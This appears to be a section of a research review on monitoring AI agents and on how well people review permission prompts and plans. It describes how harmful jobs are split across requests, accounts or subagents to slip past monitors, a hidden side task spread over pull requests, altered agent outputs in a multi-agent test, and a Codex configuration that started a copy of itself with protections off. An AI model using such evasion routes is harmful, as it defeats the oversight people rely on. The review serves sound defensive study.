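Reading the history cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to 4%. But a monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78%, which is surprisingly high. In many of these conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the last part arrived. A monitor without the history would presumably do worse on tasks where each part is harmless on its own.

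Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, but they seem less accidental than the early alarms in the StepShield tests. In 20 of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, the conversation already contained some harmful content, so a company might welcome the alarm.

When the agent refused at the first harmful point, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations with most of the models tested. A company might be less happy with this result, since nothing harmful had happened in those conversations, but it may still want to know that a user keeps asking.

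The monitor instructed to judge whether the tasks were harmful together did best on split tasks but was useless against prompt injection, where it flagged at least 63% of harmless conversations, as the table's last column shows. Instructing a monitor to judge the agent's latest action, with the history as context, worked against both kinds of attack.

Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough to catch a harmful task split into parts. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several pull requests. Monitors that just had more history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it. Small pull requests are easier to check, but a team that asks its agent for them should also have someone read the whole series.

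### Linking sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads only one conversation cannot connect it to the user's other conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a misuse campaign that took advantage of this, summarized in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). The attackers targeted thirty victims and used their own software to divide the work into small tasks for Claude Code that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign later by combining evidence from separate sessions, so the review caught it only after the agents had done the work.

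If a user keeps the same account, the service can keep a history of their prompts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, first tried a monitor that reads a user's most recent prompts. It worked when a large share of them were harmful but failed when most were harmless. They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a model judge them together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this raised Llama-3-70B's score from 0.71 to 0.86. A smaller guard model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can reason about the prompts together. Even then, false positives rose considerably when harmful prompts made up a small share of the user's history.

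The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built in 2026 also works across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar requests from any account.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious items in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request.

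Only a small share of requests reached the last step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay. The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity tasks divided among accounts and hidden in ordinary agent traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
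|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Linking accounts roughly halved the number of wrongly refused conversations at the same detection rate. However, at that setting the monitor still missed a third of the campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 of 27,200. Its advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

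Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor and found weaknesses in the grouping, which the researchers fixed. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but more text within one long conversation soon stopped improving detection.

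*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) links requests by meaning, without using account information. It uses a small model trained to give similar vectors to the parts of the same harmful aim, even when they concern different subjects. TwinGate stores a vector for every past request and blocks a new request if its vector is close enough to an earlier one. It also uses a second, unmodified model to find near-duplicates of past requests and reuses the earlier verdict for them, so a common harmless question doesn't trigger the block.

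TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, so the user had usually already received one or two answers. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one delayed the average first block to request 4.11 and cut the share of tasks caught to 51%.

False positives matter most for people who legitimately need the same piece of help as an attacker. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 1% on wrong blocks for such people and 0.5% for unrelated requests. When the service could not link the attacker's identities, none of the ten defenses they tested stopped split tasks within those limits. They explain that the service's records can be identical whether several strangers each ask for one harmless piece of help or a single person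 collects all the answers, so no analysis of the requests alone can distinguish the two cases.

### Sparse evidence in long records

Joining records creates another problem, because a few important steps may be scattered among hundreds of routine ones. Hong and colleagues describe three patterns that make long records hard to judge: very few steps show any sign of danger, an early step becomes significant only after a much later one, or several steps are dangerous only in combination.

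A monitor that takes notes during a run has to choose what to keep before later steps show what matters. TRACE, the method Hong and colleagues propose, waits for the complete record. One model, the Compressor, converts the whole record into 16 vectors. Another, the Reader, then reads the original record with those vectors attached and estimates the probability that the run was unsafe. The vectors direct the Reader toward the important steps, while the original text preserves details lost in compression. The training data labels each whole run safe or unsafe but doesn't identify the important steps, so the system has to learn which ones they are.

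With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the accuracy figures were:

| Method | ASSEBench (varied agent runs) | R-Judge (mostly two or three turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.2% | 92.4% |
| MAGE, which keeps written notes during the run | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 93.4% |

TRACE's advantage nearly disappeared on the short records, as expected if the advantage comes from gathering scattered evidence. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues lengthened the context of 200 cases in stages, up to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%.

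That test put the most relevant paragraphs first, so it measured whether padding distracts a monitor, but not whether the monitor can connect an early clue with a late one. The experiments also limited records to 32,000 tokens, which a run of a few hundred steps can easily exceed.

TRACE also missed some harmful combinations of steps. In one case, a user asked an agent to find all patients with Huntington's disease and email their details to a doctor. The agent searched the patient records, looked up the doctor and sent the email without checking for consent or a secure channel. Each step looked like routine office work, and TRACE labeled the run safe.

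TRACE suits review of finished work better than checks before each action, because Hong and colleagues trained it to judge complete records and left its use during a run to future work. It takes about 0.18 seconds per record, so running it before each of 200 actions would add only about 37 seconds. But it needs about twice as much memory as a model with ordinary training, and a person can't read the 16 vectors to learn why it flagged a run.

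### Hand-offs between agents

A main agent can divide its work among subagents. Suppose the user in the branch cleanup said only "clean up old branches", and the main agent tells a subagent to delete fourteen named branches from the shared server. The subagent has its own conversation, where that instruction appears as the user's message. A checker that compares each command with the user's message would find an explicit request to delete exactly those branches, which the real user never made.

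Anthropic therefore has auto mode check the delegation before the subagent starts, while the classifier can still distinguish a task the agent chose from one the user requested. This check can block the subagent from starting. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions, because a prompt injection may have redirected it. This second check can only attach a warning to the results, which the main agent still receives and has to decide how to handle.

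The delegation check should work well when a single instruction goes beyond the user's request. The check is harder if the agent splits a harmful job into harmless-looking tasks for several subagents. The classifier's input includes the earlier delegations, since they are tool calls, but it has to detect that the tasks are harmful in combination. Anthropic has not published separate error rates for these checks.

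*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) compares defenses in a simulated financial company with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance. The researchers either altered one agent's output or made changes to several agents' outputs that supported each other. For example, one agent might understate the risk of a transfer while another lowered its fraud score. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, and its last two columns cover the tests with several altered agents.

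| Defense | One agent altered | Several agents altered | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 69% | 2% | 58 seconds |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 57% | 63% | 2% | 54 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 33% | 44% | 27% | 62 seconds |
| ToolSafe | 47% | 63% | 7% | 71 seconds |
| IntegrityGuard | 25% | 12% | 40% | 36 seconds |

ToolSafe checks individual steps and barely helped in systems with several agents. IntegrityGuard, which Rahman and colleagues designed, reads each specialist's completed work before passing its answer on. It compares the answer with the assigned task and the tool results, and replaces it with a blocking message if they conflict. IntegrityGuard used about 50% more tokens than running with no defense but took less time, probably because a block often ended the process early.

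A company could hardly use a check that blocks 40% of harmless requests. IntegrityGuard's success is also limited evidence that it can catch split tasks, since it judges each agent separately and caught these attacks because the altered agents misreported something. It would find no conflict if every agent honestly completed a harmless-looking piece of a harmful job.

### Whether plan review solves the problem

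Plan review helps against split tasks when one plan contains all the parts, because the reviewer can see them together. The burner and the napkins in the PlanGuard example are such a case.

Plan review can miss a harmful task when the user splits it across several requests, because the reviewer gets a separate plan for each one. Every plan can be complete and specific, and the agent can follow it exactly, without any of the plans revealing the user's aim. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, the attackers' own software divided the work, so someone reviewing plans inside Claude Code would have seen only the pieces.

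The reviewer could keep earlier plans and read them together. Plans are much shorter than full records, so this would take less work than rereading every tool call. However, the reviewer would struggle as much as any other monitor to decide which sessions belong together, and would miss whatever the agents did outside their plans.

Plan review is more likely to work with subagents, because the company controls the main agent and can require it to list every job it intends to delegate before any of them starts. A reviewer could then compare the whole list with the user's request, in addition to checking each delegation. The reviewer would need to check the list again whenever the main agent added a job.

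### The privacy cost of linking sessions

These monitors all work better with access to more of users' past requests, and nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat false alarms as both an ethical and a practical question.

The designs intrude in different ways. Keeping 30 suspicious prompts per account stores relatively little, but it links a person to the most embarrassing or alarming things they have typed. TwinGate needs no names, but it stores a representation of every request from everyone. It can also refuse one person's question because a stranger asked a related one earlier, and the person cannot know this or dispute it. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built has a language model read suspicious material from different customers together, which may break a company's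 promises to keep customers' data separate.

Stronger identity checks would make linking more reliable, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues point out that they reduce users' access and privacy. People who can't prove who they are, or have good reason not to, would lose the service or have to accept a weaker version of it.

The case for linking sessions is strongest inside a company, where the agent can reach customer records or payment systems. Employees already sign in under their own names, so linking by account requires no new identification, and the employer can limit it to sessions that use dangerous permissions. That limit would spare much ordinary work from scrutiny, but the monitor would miss any part of a split task that needed no special access. Linking is far more intrusive for a public chatbot with anonymous users, and the evidence that it works there is weaker.

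## How well people review plans and permission prompts

A person has to review whatever a monitor flags, and most agent products also leave other decisions to people. Developers disagree about which other decisions people should make.

Some people want a human to approve each risky action. That person may have information that the checker lacks, such as who still needs a branch, and will have to answer for any damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on production systems, which customers rely on. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says.

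Others want people to review the plan and a model to review individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Users already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. But choosing a plan is different from checking it for danger, and the dispute depends on how well people do the checking.

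### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts, the messages that ask a user to approve a tool call. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

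The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's published counts give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have helped very little. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%.

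The testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of the testers' decline, but testers who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the later group.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose. A developer would presumably look harder at a command that could delete her own database. But even if she caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, she would catch 54%, well short of the classifier's 89%.

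Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The classifier is better suited to clearly dangerous commands, and it did far worse on the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues gave it. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the study. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

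### When danger is common

People did much better in two smaller studies from outside Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each. Half of the decisions were about requests that broke the user's stated limits.

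The table compares people who used ordinary prompts and decided on every action themselves.

| Study | Prompts per person | Bad requests among them | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | One | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Yan | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |

How often bad requests appeared probably explains some of the gap between the studies, but it can't explain all of it, because the studies also differ in their participants and in the kinds of danger. A reviewer who sees a bad request every second or third time has good reason to keep looking, while a developer who has just approved fifty harmless commands doesn't expect the next one to be different. Real coding work is much closer to Anthropic's setup.

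Sending people fewer prompts did not solve the problem in Yan's study. A second group reviewed only the ten actions a model had flagged, which included all seven unauthorized ones. They approved 142 of 308 unauthorized requests, or 46%. Automatically blocking the flagged actions would have stopped all seven unauthorized ones, but also three of the eleven actions the tasks required. Some approvals may have been deliberate. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome.

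Giving reviewers more information helped. In one of the cases that Hossain and colleagues used, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Each of four groups of 20 people used a different prompt:

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
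|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's limits and a full log also added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The groups were small, so the further gain from organizing those facts better could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Fifty decisions at that pace would take about 28 minutes, so detailed prompts suit a few important actions rather than every command.

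### How users avoid the prompts

In everyday use, people can turn off many of the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are almost as permissive, such as allowing every Python command. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users with such broad rules could be nearly half or about a quarter.

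A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

OpenAI had the same problem with its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of them allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with the usual protections off.

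These shortcuts can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and links 105 of them to failures of user review. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

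People who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If an agent offers to remember approvals, a tired user could therefore permanently allow an action without having considered it carefully.

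People who write rules in advance still approve unauthorized requests. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorized requests they were asked about under those rules.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

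Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, because that also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 4,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 96 auto mode sessions, even though auto mode had the lower rate among flagged sessions.

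Users also chose their own mode, so if developers switch to manual approval for production work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for production-level harm. A "manual" session may also have broad rules that approve most commands without anyone reading them. The comparison is therefore a fair test of manual approval as people use it, but not of approval by someone who reads every prompt.

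### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they receive but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is probably true, but the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers.

People may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different software library, wanting a smaller change, or realizing they asked for the wrong thing. A command to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. If almost all commands are safe, even a perfect reviewer would approve almost all of them, so the 3% rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of carelessness.

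Suppose users read 1,000 plans, ten of them dangerous, and reject 390 purely on taste. On average, they would reject about four of the dangerous plans by chance. They might still approve revised versions of those four. If a user objects only to the choice of library, the agent may change the library and keep the dangerous step.

Anthropic planted dangerous commands to see whether people would catch them, but it has not published a similar test of plans. Researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans to find out whether people catch those steps.

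### Flawed plans for everyday tasks

The closest evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used a simulated assistant, built on the now very old GPT-3.5 Turbo, for six everyday tasks. Three of the assistant's plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

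The researchers rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 5. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. Each range below covers the averages of two groups.

| Task | Starting plan | Right about the plan, without editing | Right about the plan, with editing | Plan quality before editing | Plan quality after editing |
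|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–20% | 13–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 17–20% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 7–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm | Good | 94–97% | 80–90% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flight booking | Good | 84–87% | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Participants were right about half the time overall, the same as if they had trusted every plan. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made the good plans worse. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

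The scoring understates how well people judged the plans. The flawed credit card plan still produced the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, but anyone who trusted it was marked wrong. The currency task is a fairer test. Its plan put two transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody edited the plan. At least 80% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got a correct result. The tutorial had explained the rule, but it was specific to this system and easy to forget.

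He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that checking actions helped more consistently than editing plans, although the benefit was clear in only one task, which involved a trip to Japan. The plan for that task was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%.

This counts against having people review only plans. But the tasks needed only a few actions, so participants never faced the long series of prompts that tires reviewers. The flaws also caused failed errands rather than serious harm. People might be more alert when a plan would delete a customer database, if the deletion is listed in the plan.

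### How experienced users supervise agents

Experienced users are more likely to stop approving actions one at a time. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

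Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but some interruptions may replace refusals, since someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. They most often did so to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. An interruption can also come too late, since a deletion may finish before the user has read the command. Anthropic adds that its data are mostly about software, where people can test the result,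 and that this style of supervision may work less well in other fields.

### Reviewing high-stakes changes by hand

Anthropic found that people miss 86% of dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Review may work better in this case because a developer who reviews only production changes sees fewer prompts and knows that each one matters. The results from Hossain and colleagues also suggest that she would do better if the prompt included the limits she originally set and the relevant history.

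Some of Anthropic's customers already choose which actions to review based on who the actions would affect. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

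These are customer stories on a vendor's website, and they don't show how many mistakes such reviewers catch. A company could measure this by occasionally showing its reviewers a fake dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers, and recording how often they refuse it.
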